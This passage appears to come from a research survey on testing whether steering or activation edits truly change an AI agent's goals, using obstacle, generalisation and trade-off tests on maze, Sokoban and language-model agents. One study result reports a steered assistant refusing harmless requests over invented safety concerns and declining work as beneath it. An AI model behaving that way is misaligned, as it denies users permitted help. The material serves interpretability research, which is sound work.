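Estimating *R*<sub>able</sub> is the hard part. In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues added the errors from that task at random to the true heights in the tower task, then picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average over 10,000 such simulations estimated how well the model would do if it measured as carefully as it could.

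Most models did worse than that, often because they took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to that level.

One could calculate the score separately for the old and new targets, before and after the edit, and estimate the agent's ability with the edit in place. The figures below are invented and assume that an agent moving at random reaches the old target in 10% of mazes.

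| | Reaches the old target | Could reach it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 82% | 90% | 0.9 |
| After edit A | 18% | 90% | 0.1 |
| After edit B | 18% | 20% | 0.8 |

The agent rarely reaches the old target after either edit, so its success rate alone can't distinguish them. After edit A it is still able to reach the old target, whereas after edit B it does nearly as well as its reduced ability allows. If edit A retargeted the agent, its score for the new target should also have risen, say from 0.1 to 0.8. If that score didn't rise, the agent may just have stopped pursuing anything.

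An error of 3 percentage points in the success rate would change edit B's score by 0.3, because only 10 points separate random behaviour from the agent's best. The fall in ability from 90% to 20% is the more reliable sign of what went wrong.

It is also harder to measure whether an agent could reach the target after an edit. Everitt and colleagues assume that a short subtask demands less motivation than a long task. That assumption may fail for an agent with a new goal, which might ignore the old target even when it is two steps away. One solution is to put the new target where the old one used to be. If the edited agent gets there, it can still travel those routes.

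The edited system may no longer be able to recognize the old target. To test this in a language model, a researcher can ask it where the target is. With a maze network, a researcher could try to decode the target's position from the activations, though the network may not be able to use this information.

### When a new goal should change some abilities

Requiring an edited system's skills to stay unchanged can be too strict. Suppose an edit makes a robot sort blocks by colour instead of building tall towers. The robot no longer needs to measure the blocks' heights. If it stops, a test based on its work will record a lost skill, even though the robot may still be able to measure. Everitt and colleagues' models also measured less during larger tasks, although they could do better when measuring was the whole task.

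A researcher can test whether an edited robot has lost a skill or only stopped using it by making the skill useful for the new goal. For example, if a robot stopped measuring blocks when its goal changed to sorting them, the researcher can use bins that accept only blocks shorter than 7 cm, so that it has to measure again. If it measures as well as before the edit, it kept the skill. If it measures badly and its weights have been fixed since the edit, the edit is probably interfering with the skill, because disuse can't weaken a skill while the weights stay the same. This doesn't hold if the robot continues training after the edit, because training can overwrite skills that it doesn't reward.

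An edit can also make a model seem to have gained a skill. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes an agent that made 67 tool calls without steering and never ran code. With a vector for autonomy, it made 111 calls, and 48% of them ran code. The vector probably didn't teach the model to program but made it readier to act, which was the main effect of all five trait vectors in the study. A researcher who measured coding skill by how often the model ran code would have underestimated the unsteered model, and could wrongly conclude that an edit that reduced this number had damaged the skill.

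Perception is the hardest ability to judge. A mouse with a new goal might stop working out where the cheese is. Its behavior, and perhaps its internals too, would then resemble those of a mouse that can no longer see cheese. A tester could make the cheese relevant again by choosing the square beside it as the new target. A mouse that can still see the cheese could use it to find the square.

But the maze network learned only to reach cheese, and even before any edit it may be unable to use the cheese's position for anything else. Its skill at finding cheese and its goal of reaching cheese might then be the same computation, in which case no edit could change one without the other.

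## Whether the system finds another way when the route is blocked

In 1890, the psychologist William James compared iron filings with Romeo to explain what marks out purposeful action. Filings near a magnet fly straight towards it. Their path is fixed, so if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card and stay there, although a short detour round its edge would bring them to the metal. Romeo also takes the straightest path to Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if someone builds a wall, he climbs it or looks for a way round. His end is fixed, and he can change his path to reach it.

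An edited agent that walks to a new place in an open maze could have a new goal, or it could just be following a new route. To find out which, the experimenter has to block its path.

### The obstacle test

An obstacle test has four steps:

1. Record the route by which the edited system usually reaches the target.
2. Block that route and leave at least one other open, preferably one that starts with a move the system wouldn't make if the usual route were clear.
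3. Run the system again with exactly the same edit.
4. Compare how often it reaches the target with how often it does so under a random-direction edit of the same size, and with how often the unedited system gets there when it has a reason to go.

The third step matters because if the experimenter adjusts the edit to suit the new layout, the experimenter, rather than the system, may have found the detour. Comparing the edited system with the unedited one shows whether the system can find the detour at all.

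A system that passes is probably not following a local pull, which would leave it stuck against the barrier like the filings. A system acting from habit should also fail, because its old response no longer leads to the target.

A system could have a second habit in reserve, however. James described experiments in which a headless frog used its right foot to wipe a drop of acid off its right knee. When the experimenter amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one. Some physiologists of the time saw this as evidence of purpose in the spinal cord, but the cord might simply contain two reflexes, one of which takes over when the other fails. Ruling this out for a network takes many different obstacles, because the network is unlikely to have a ready-made response to each of them.

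This test can't rule out that the edit changed the system's belief about where the target is rather than its goal. For example, Romeo would climb the wall just as readily if he were wrong about which house was Juliet's.

The maze study with the cheese-seeking mouse couldn't have used this kind of test, because its mazes had no loops, so a barrier on the route would have sealed off the target. The closest experiments used Sokoban.

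### Editing the route of a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play on 8×8 boards with four boxes. The agent had no built-in model of how the game works. Unlike the maze network, it has a memory that carries over from move to move. The memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board.

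The researchers first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which side. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe has a separate vector for each possible answer: up, down, left, right or never. The researchers then used these as steering vectors for individual squares:

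$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here *g* with the subscript *x*,*y* is the list of 32 numbers for one square in one layer, and *w*ₖ is the probe's vector for answer *k*. Adding the "never" vector to a square's numbers should make the agent plan as if it won't go there.

The researchers built two kinds of level. In one, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. In the other, three boxes stood next to targets, and the agent could push the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. Without the edit, the agent took the short route. The edit added "never" along the short route at every step. It also added a direction at the start of the long route until the agent or box had set off that way. There were 25 levels of each kind, which the researchers rotated and reflected to make 200.

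The figures below show how often the agent solved the level by the long route. The random vectors had about the same length as the probes' vectors.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

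The probe vectors clearly did better than the random ones, but the random ones did surprisingly well at changing the agent's route. The edit disturbs the squares on the short route at every step, and perhaps many kinds of disturbance there are enough to deter the agent. Across five sets of random vectors, the success rate had a standard deviation of between 33 and 38 percentage points, so some sets must have worked often and others hardly at all. A single random set could therefore have given a very misleading baseline.

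Bush and colleagues also varied the edit. It worked less well when it was too weak or too strong. Leaving out the "never" vectors also reduced success, much more for the agent's route than for the box's. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares, and plans the boxes' routes differently.

### Why a new route is not a new goal

In every run counted as a success, the agent still put all four boxes on targets. The edit changed how the agent did this but not the outcome, which is the reverse of retargeting.

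The two kinds of edit are easy to confuse if the experimenter only watches where the agent goes first. If an agent sets off down a long corridor after an edit, its goal might seem to be something at the far end. Blocking the corridor with a wall would help show whether it is. If the edit changed only the route, the agent should take the short path, or any other path that lets it finish the puzzle. If the edit made the far end of the corridor the agent's goal, the agent should look for another way there.

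In five levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall after their unedited agent's first step, blocking the route along which it planned to push a box. Each time, the probes then showed a plan to push the box to its target by a different route. These are hand-built examples with no success rate, but they suggest that the agent can replan during a game, which an obstacle test requires. The researchers didn't run such a test on the edited agent.

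The reverse change, removing a wall to open a better route, altered the agent's plan in three of five examples. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent treats some plans as finished and stops searching. Blocking an old route is therefore a better test than opening a new one, since an agent may ignore a shortcut while still pursuing its target.

In another Sokoban experiment, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024, *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*) used similar vectors to direct a box on an almost empty board for the first four steps. When they stopped the edit, the agent worked out a shorter path and took that instead. An agent that had acquired the goal of following the imposed route would have stayed on it. But this was only one level, and the agent might have behaved differently if the edit had continued.

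In another of their levels, two equally good paths led to the same box. The unedited agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. An edit that favoured one path made the agent follow it consistently. The edit had only settled which path the agent took, but someone comparing the two walks might have concluded that it made the agent more purposeful.

### How the network finds another route

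*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in the same network. Many of the network's channels stand for a direction of movement. A high value at a square in one of the "right" channels means the agent will push a box to the right when the box gets there. The network builds a plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time.

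Walls produce negative values in these channels. When a path runs into a wall, the negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path replace it. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. So when a route fails, this network can build another one between the same box and target, which the filings cannot do.

The researchers also edited several groups of channels to see whether they could make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to take. They tested this on 10,000 moves:

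| Channels edited | Agent took the new move |
|---|---|
| Next move, for the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Planned paths of the boxes | 86.3% |
| Planned path of the agent | 53.2% |

The last figure is low partly because the agent's own path only matters when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was. The edits that score best on this measure act directly on the next move, and they are also the least likely to have changed a goal. An agent edited to always move up will walk up to a wall and stay there until the edit ends. If experimenters choose an edit only by how reliably it redirects the agent, they could easily pick one that is certain to fail an obstacle test.

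Someone might instead try to give this network a new target by editing the channels that mark where the targets are. If the edit worked, the network should build a path back from the false target and replan when a wall blocked that path. The agent would then pass the obstacle test, but the simplest description would be that it was still trying to put boxes on targets and was wrong about where one was.

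### Failures caused by poor planning

A system may fail an obstacle test because the detour is too hard to work out. Bush and colleagues built levels with a box next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable, so the agent has to push that box out of the way first.

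When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed to stand still for three extra steps at the start, which gave the network more time to compute. In a similar set of 200 levels, it solved none without extra time and the great majority with it. The agent was presumably pursuing the same outcome in both cases, so its failures are weak evidence about its goal.

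Editing the plan could have the same effect as extra time. When the researchers added the vector for stepping into the corridor, or the vector for pushing the box aside, the agent solved levels it would otherwise have failed. An edit can therefore make a system better at taking detours without changing its goal.

Extra time to compute doesn't always help. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues adapted their network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved these up to a size of 15×15, but from 16×16 it failed however long it had to compute, because it couldn't plan far enough. Taufeeque and colleagues made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as large, which made long paths more stable. The network then solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

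The detours in an obstacle test should be no longer than those the unedited system can manage. If the system can make use of extra time, the experimenter should allow that time before counting a failure.

### Rotated grids, keys and doors

The grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues with the language model GPT-OSS-20B offer a template for obstacle tests on language models. The researchers made several of the comparisons that such a test needs, though they didn't edit the model's goal.

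The model did about as well on the reflected, rotated and swapped grids as on the originals. These changes preserve a grid's size, wall density and shortest-route length, so the task stays equally difficult. Across 300 pairs of grids, the smallest *p*-value in these comparisons was 0.18 for the share of optimal moves and 0.31 for the share of runs that reached the exit.

These changes can reveal that an edit merely pushes the agent in a fixed direction. If an edit only makes "up" more likely, the agent will reach a target above it but fail when the experimenter turns the grid upside down. An average over many grids can hide this failure. If the targets already lie in all directions, rotating the grids helps the agent on some and hurts it on others, and these effects cancel out in the average. Reporting success separately for each target direction is safer.

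Arghal and colleagues also placed a locked door across the only way to the exit, so that the model had to fetch a key. It reached the exit in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. A local pull towards the exit would not lead the agent to fetch a key. However, the prompt made the task easier by explaining that a key opens the door and telling the model to get the key first if a door blocked its path. A harder version would explain what keys do but leave the model to work out that it needs one.

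The grids with a useless key and no door make a good control. If the model collected keys only because they attracted it, it should have collected them about as often without a door as with one. It collected the key in 17% of runs without a door and 100% of runs with one, so most of the collecting depended on the door. An experimenter could run the same two tests on an edited model, placing the key in the opposite direction from the new target.

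The researchers also tried to redirect the model with activation patching. They used pairs of 7×7 grids in which either the agent or the exit had moved, chosen so that no move was optimal in both. Copying activations from one grid to the other at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying them at all layers did. In 144 control runs, where the same move was optimal in both grids, patching left the model's move unchanged, so patching doesn't seem to have damaged the model.

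These patches target the model's beliefs about where the agent and the exit are. Copying the activations for the whole grid at every layer is close to showing the model the other grid. The model should then go round walls to reach the exit's new position, as it would on any other grid, but its goal would still be to reach the exit.

All of these grids were fully visible. When most of the grid was hidden until the model came near, GPT-OSS-20B and the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking both retraced their steps and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. Newer models may do better, but an experimenter who wants to use hidden obstacles should first check that the unedited model can handle them. Otherwise, a model could fail to find the way round because it doesn't remember where the walls are.

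### A maze that starts the wrong way

This example uses invented numbers to show how to analyse an obstacle test. An edit is supposed to make an agent pursue square T. The agent starts at S in each of two mazes, which differ by one wall.

```
Open maze              Blocked maze

# # # # # # # # #      # # # # # # # # #
# . . . . . . . #      # . . . . . . . #
# . # # # # # . #      # . # # # # # . #
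# . . S . . T . #      # . . S . # T . #
# # # # # # # # #      # # # # # # # # #
```

In the open maze, T is three steps to the right. In the blocked maze, a step to the right leads to a dead end. The only route to T starts to the left and is 13 steps long, and its first four steps take the agent farther from T.

The experimenter makes 25 designs of this kind and uses each in eight orientations, which gives 200 pairs of mazes. For each pair, the experimenter records whether the agent's first move takes it away from T. The statistic that separates most of the explanations is the difference between the two mazes:

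$$\Delta = P(\text{away first} \mid \text{blocked}) - P(\text{away first} \mid \text{open})$$

If the agent navigates perfectly, the explanations predict the following:

| Explanation | Away first, open | Away first, blocked | Δ | Reaches T when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T is the agent's new goal | 0% | 100% | 100 points | 100% |
| The agent believes its old target is at T | 0% | 100% | 100 points | 100% |
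| A pull straight towards T | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% |
| A pull to the right, wherever T is | 25% | 25% | 0 points | 0% |
| A habit of taking the long way round | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 100% |

The last row shows why the success rate in the blocked maze isn't enough. An agent with a habit of taking the long way round always reaches T there, but it also takes the long way when the short one is open. The pull to the right gives 25% because the eight orientations put T in each of the four directions twice, so "right" leads away from T in a quarter of the mazes, with or without the wall.

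Suppose the experiment gives these results:

| Agent | Away first, open | Away first, blocked | Δ | Reaches T when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the edit | 6% | 78% | 72 points | 74% |
| With a random edit of the same size | 22% | 26% | 4 points | 5% |
| Unedited, with its old target at T | 3% | 91% | 88 points | 90% |

The edited agent's choice of direction depends strongly on whether the short route is open, but with the random edit it depends on this hardly at all. This is good evidence against both pulls and the habit. The edited agent does somewhat worse than the unedited agent does with its real target on the same square. The edit may have made the agent pursue T less strongly, or it may have slightly damaged its navigation.

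To estimate the uncertainty in the 72-point result, the experimenter should calculate Δ separately for each of the 25 designs. If the 25 values have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average is 20/√25, or 4 points. Treating all 200 pairs as independent would understate the uncertainty, because the eight orientations of a design share its peculiarities. The same applies to the 200 Sokoban levels of each kind, which also came from 25 designs.

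The first two explanations predict the same result in every column, so no amount of data from these mazes can distinguish them. Adding walls would not help, since an agent that wrongly believes its old target is at T will look for a way there as persistently as one that wants to reach T itself. The experimenter has to change something about the target instead of the route to it, for example by putting T where the unedited agent usually ignores its old target, because an agent with a false belief should ignore T there too.

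## Whether the new target is pursued in environments the edit was not built for

If an edited agent gets around every wall to reach a certain spot, its goal might be the object there, the spot itself, that side of the maze, or anything of the object's colour. As with the gem in the small grids, only new layouts can show which.

### Settings that separate the candidate targets

The experimenter lists what the edited agent might be pursuing, then builds settings in which those candidates lead to different choices. Suppose an edit is meant to make an agent pursue a green key, and the researchers tuned it in mazes where the green key was always in the left arm. Three new mazes, each with two arms, can separate four candidates:

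| What the agent is after | Blue key left, green key right | Green ball left, blue key right | Green ball left, green key right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The green key | Right | Either | Right |
| The left arm | Left | Left | Left |
| Anything green | Right | Left | Either |
| Any key | Either | Right | Right |

Every row is different, but the first maze alone can't distinguish an agent whose goal is the green key from one whose goal is anything green. "Either" is a prediction about many runs, and testing it requires a baseline from the unedited agent, which may already prefer blue keys to green balls.

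As in an obstacle test, the edit has to stay the same in all of these mazes.

Brown and Young used this design on a large scale with unedited maze agents. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair. The objects differed in colour and shape, and some had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training. If an agent has trained on a red cross, its choice between a blue cross and a red ring shows which feature influences it more. Shape usually had more influence than colour. But an earlier agent, which had learned to reach a yellow gem, followed colour and almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. A researcher therefore can't assume which feature of a target an edited agent will follow.

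Brown and Young's single score per object could also help to diagnose an edit. Under their model, the probability that the agent chooses A over B depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If an agent chooses A over B in 73% of runs, and B over C in 73%, it should choose A over C in 88%. One could fit a score for each object to such choices before and after an edit, then compare the scores. An edit that made the green key the target should raise that key's score much more than the others. If the scores of all green objects rise together, the agent is pursuing a colour, and if all the scores move closer together, the edit has only made the agent less selective.

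### A maze agent that collects keys in order

These tests matter because a network can reuse the same channels for different objects, as it does in the later maze agent with several targets. That agent has to fetch a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, to open the doors between it and a gem.

In a 2026 study, researchers put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no doors and with one of the four objects in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but in 93% of runs it went for the blue key. The researchers then added the same constant to every activation in one layer. With a constant of +4.8, the agent went for the green key in 94% of runs. The best result for the red key in that layer was 52%, with a constant of −5.8. The agent still navigated well, though it more often collected nothing when the constant was extreme.

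According to the researchers, strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze where the agent still has something to collect. These values rise as it collects the objects. In one channel, the average went from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. Raising every activation therefore makes the network's state resemble its state later in the game, when the agent already has the blue key and the green key comes next.

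If that is right, the edit changed something like a belief about progress, and the agent was still trying to collect the objects in the usual order. But this explanation doesn't account for why lowering the activations should lead to the red key. The effects also differed between layers. With a constant of +0.30 in an earlier layer, the agent went for the red key in 75% of runs. The best layer for the gem was the first, where the agent went for it in 50% of runs. The researchers couldn't tell in advance which constant would lead to which object.

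Putting the doors back would be a good test. An agent whose goal was the green key would fetch the blue key first if it needed the blue key to unlock a door on the way. An agent that acted as if it already had the blue key would go straight to the locked door and get stuck.

The researchers also set the activations to zero in three of the four arms, which made the agent avoid those places, probably by removing the signal that there was something to collect. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, so the edit could have been mistaken for perfect retargeting to the object there. But when the researchers shuffled the objects, the agent kept avoiding the zeroed arms, whatever was in them. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce this effect every time.

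A third kind of edit set one channel to a chosen value at a single location, which could draw the agent there. Different ranges of values worked for different objects, but most of the successful values were well beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. The researchers think these edits exploit structure in the weights that the network may not use in ordinary play, which is a reason to doubt that they would work the same way in other levels.

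The 94% result also comes from the kind of maze in which the researchers searched for the best constant, so it shows how well the edit worked where they tuned it. Most of the study used a single saved version of one small network.

Choosing an arm of a cross is also a short task. *Searching for Goals*, a blog post, describes an attempt to find and change the goals of a small agent in a toy open-ended environment. It concludes that the agent had goal-dependent reflexes that could be at least partly retargeted, but no long-range planning that could be retargeted. An edit that redirects an agent over a few steps therefore needs a separate test on longer tasks.

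### A vector that changes which task a language model chooses

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested an edit across a much wider range of situations. They gave Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and let it choose which one to complete. They used its choices among 6,000 tasks to calculate a score for how much it favoured each one. They then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the model's activations, and used the probe's weights as a "preference vector".

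The probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the scores of new tasks. When the researchers left one of 14 topics out of training and tested the probe on that topic, the correlation was still 0.83. The vector therefore encodes more than which topics the model prefers.

To steer the model, the researchers added the vector to the activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the other. With the vector scaled to 6% of the activations' normal size, the model chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. With the signs reversed, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The result was similar whether the tasks were both harmful, both harmless or one of each. The researchers chose 6% after seeing the results for these 150 pairs, so the 99% and 1% figures may slightly overstate the effect.

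The vector came from the model's default assistant character, but it also worked when a prompt gave the model one of six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel villain. The personas' preferences differed widely, and the villain's had a slightly negative correlation with the assistant's. On average, steering moved the choice rate from about 5% to about 95%, and the least responsive persona shifted by 81 percentage points.

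When prompted to play a villain, the model chose a harmless task if the researchers had added the vector to that task. If the vector had only made the model follow its persona prompt more closely, it should have pushed the villain towards harmful tasks wherever the researchers added it.

### One edited goal or a general signal of liking

The same vector could make Gemma choose almost any task, depending on which words the researchers added it to. The vector seems to represent that something is good, but not which thing. A goal has to include what the agent wants, and the researchers supplied that part themselves, separately for each pair of tasks.

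The difference became clearer when Gilg and colleagues steered the model during open-ended conversation, with no task singled out. Under the villain persona, the vector raised an AI judge's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.1 to 4.9. Under the default assistant persona, the rating stayed around 1, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength. The assistant did change in other ways, turning down work as beneath it under strong positive steering and refusing harmless requests over invented safety concerns under strong negative steering.

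If the vector had given the model one new goal, we would expect the personas to become more alike, at least in what they pursued. Instead, the vector strengthened whichever persona was active. This is better explained if the vector carries a general signal of liking, though "liking" may be too narrow, because the probe also scored true statements higher than false ones.

Suppose an edit added a vector wherever a prompt mentioned cheese. The model would probably choose tasks about cheese across many topics and personas. The edit could have given the model a goal of getting cheese, or the word alone could be triggering the preference. To test this, one could offer the model two plans that don't mention cheese, one of which will produce some. A model with the new goal should prefer that plan, while an edit that depends on the word would have no effect.

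Two other results make it harder to equate the vector with the model's preferences. Removing it from the activations left 98–99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, so Gemma can choose without it. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a similar probe predicted preferences better than in Gemma, but steering with it moved choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma at a similar steering strength. The Qwen test was only a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, but it suggests that an edit that works across many settings in one model may not work in another.

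A vector built for one trait can also have general effects. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* reports that all five trait vectors made a tool-using agent readier to act, and that the autonomy vector had a slightly larger effect on the measure of tool use than on the measure of autonomy. A researcher who measured only autonomy would have thought the edit was specific. A task in which the agent can reach the target only by waiting would distinguish a desire for the target from a general readiness to act.

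Games raise a similar problem with a model's beliefs about other players. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that vectors for a model's own behaviour are partly separable from vectors for what it expects of other players. A model that cooperates because of an edit may have come to value cooperation, or it may only expect the other player to cooperate. Telling the model what the other player has already done would remove its need to guess.

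### Steering vectors under changed prompts

Researchers began testing steering vectors outside their original setting before anyone framed the question as one about goals. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) used 40 datasets and two older chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. The researchers made each vector with an ordinary prompt, then tested it after adding text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour.

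A vector may do badly in a new setting simply because the behaviour is hard to steer there. Tan and colleagues therefore compared it with a vector made in the new setting:

$$\text{relative steerability} = \frac{s(v_{\text{old}}, \text{new setting})}{s(v_{\text{new}}, \text{new setting})}$$

Here *s* is how steeply the model's preference for the wanted answer rises with the dose. If *s* is 0.6 for the old vector and 0.8 for the new one, the old vector has kept three quarters of the achievable effect.

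Behaviours that were easy to steer in the original setting were mostly easy to steer in the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the effects were weaker on average in the new settings, which a rank correlation does not show because it would stay high even if every effect halved. The vectors also tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings, although this relationship was fairly weak. This is a drawback for retargeting, because a new goal makes the most difference where the model would normally do something else.

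More recent work finds similar losses when the form of the text changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) made vectors for Apertus-8B from descriptions, dialogues and narration, and tested each of them on all three. The figures are average steering effects:

| Vector made from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 25.9 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
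| Dialogues | 12.7 | 18.6 | 5.3 |
| Narration | 23.0 | 11.1 | 21.3 |

Most vectors worked best on the kind of text they came from, and the vector from dialogues lost more than two thirds of its effect when applied to narration. But the standard deviations were between 17 and 32, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, made vectors in single-turn chat that increased or reduced refusals, then used them in agents that call tools over several turns. The vectors still worked, but often at a different dose. For Gemma-3-12B, the dose needed for half the maximum effect was 62% of the chat dose. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 20% higher than in chat, though that result becomes uncertain under a stricter choice of doses. The same vector could therefore look stronger in agents than in chat at one dose and weaker at another.

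An experimenter should test the edit across the full range of doses in the new environment and also report the result at the original dose. If the agent pursues the new target only at a higher dose, the direction still has an effect in that environment, but the original edit didn't make the agent pursue the target there.

An edit can also carry over well for a reason that has little to do with a changed goal. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B works through a list of programming steps, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They copied the outputs of 122 attention heads from a run where the model was about to write one step in Python into a run in C++. In up to 96% of cases, the model then carried out at least a substantial part of that step in C++. Because the step takes different code in C++, a fixed habit of writing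 certain words can't explain the result. But the researchers had chosen the heads for their ability to transfer steps between programming languages, so C++ wasn't a fully held-out environment.

Changing how the model reads its instructions can change what it does. The researchers' evidence suggests that the model repeatedly looks up its current aim in the prompt rather than carrying it forward from word to word. When they made a larger set of 250 attention heads read another prompt's list of steps, the model carried out the next step on that list about 94% of the time.

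Braun and colleagues' finding that very different vectors can score alike also seems to hold when the prompts change. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why this can happen with small edits, whose effect on the output is roughly *Jv*, where *J* is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each activation. If *Jv*₀ = 0 for some other direction *v*₀, adding it changes nothing:

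$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

In these experiments, adding random perpendicular directions to a vector made little difference, even when the prompts changed. Vectors made by two different methods also produced similar behaviour, including one pair that pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54). That pair is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors that had little effect would also produce similar behaviour.

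### How wide consistency has to be

Even unedited agents don't pursue the same thing in every context. Mini and colleagues' mouse went for the cheese or the corner depending on the distances. Brown and Young's scores were wrong for about one unseen pair in ten, and Gemma's preferences changed with its persona. A test that requires an edited agent to pursue its new target in every context therefore requires more consistency than unedited agents show.

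The unedited agent's own consistency is a fairer standard. In each context, the experimenter measures how often the unedited agent reaches its old target, then puts the new target in the same place and tests the edited agent. These figures are invented:

| Context | Unedited agent, old target | Edit A, new target | Edit B, new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target close to the agent | 95% | 90% | 95% |
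| Target far away | 60% | 56% | 10% |
| Another attractive object nearby | 40% | 37% | 90% |

Edit B has the same average as the unedited agent, 65%, while edit A's is 61%, but edit A preserves the unedited agent's pattern. With edit A, the agent seems to pursue the new target much as it used to pursue the old one, and to be drawn to other objects as before. Edit B seems more to attract the agent strongly to the target, but only at short range.

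An agent that mistook the new target for the old one would also produce edit A's pattern. To separate these explanations, the experimenter can put both targets in the same maze. An agent that can't tell them apart should usually go to the nearer one, whereas an agent with a new goal should pass a nearer old target to reach the new one. For this test, the edit shouldn't be much stronger than the network's normal signal, or the agent may treat the new target as an unusually attractive version of the old one.

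Some inconsistency counts against a new goal even if the average is good. Variation with distance or competing objects need not, because these also affect how unedited agents pursue their targets. But a model that had come to want the outcome described in an answer should choose that answer whichever letter is printed beside it. Tan and colleagues found that some vectors worked much better when the wanted answer was "A", and others when it was "B", although they had balanced the letters when making the vectors.

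Beyond that, how broadly to test depends on the claim. The claim that an edit makes an agent pursue the green key in mazes without doors can be tested in those mazes alone. A claim about a language model's goals in general has to be tested across its personas as well, and prompted personas may not be enough. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, the predictions of the probe from the default assistant had almost no correlation with the new character's preferences (*r* = −0.10).

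The number of contexts matters too. If the edited agent pursues its target in all *n* contexts, drawn at random from a larger set, its failure rate across that set could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 20 successes, the failure rate could be as high as about 14% (the approximation gives 15%), and after 300, as high as 1%. Running the same maze 300 times doesn't count as 300 contexts, and the bound doesn't apply to kinds of situations the experimenter left out of the set.

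## What the system gives up to reach the new target

An edited agent can pursue an object in maze after maze and still have only a weak preference for it, if pursuing it never requires giving anything up. For example, Arghal and colleagues' language model was much more likely to pick up a useless key when doing so took no extra steps.

A trade-off test makes the system give up something it values to reach the target, and increases the amount until the system stops choosing the target. Giving something up is evidence that the system values the target, because otherwise it would do better to keep what it has. A slight pull toward the target can decide between two equally good routes, but the system won't give up something it values unless the pull is stronger than its desire to keep it.

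### Value, cost and randomness

Suppose an agent can finish a level by walking through a nearby door or by going to a gem that is *c* steps farther away. If the gem is worth *v* extra steps to the agent, a simple model of its choice is

$$P(\text{gem}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v - c)/\tau}}$$

where τ sets how random the choice is. When the cost equals the value, the agent chooses the gem half the time, whatever τ is. This cost is the point of indifference. The figures below are invented. They start from an agent with *v* = 4 and τ = 1, then either double the value or make the choices four times as random.

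| Extra steps to the gem | Before the edit | Value doubled (*v* = 8) | More random (τ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 100% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 100% | 62% |
| 4 | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 12% | 88% | 38% |
| 8 | 2% | 50% | 27% |
| 10 | 0% | 12% | 18% |

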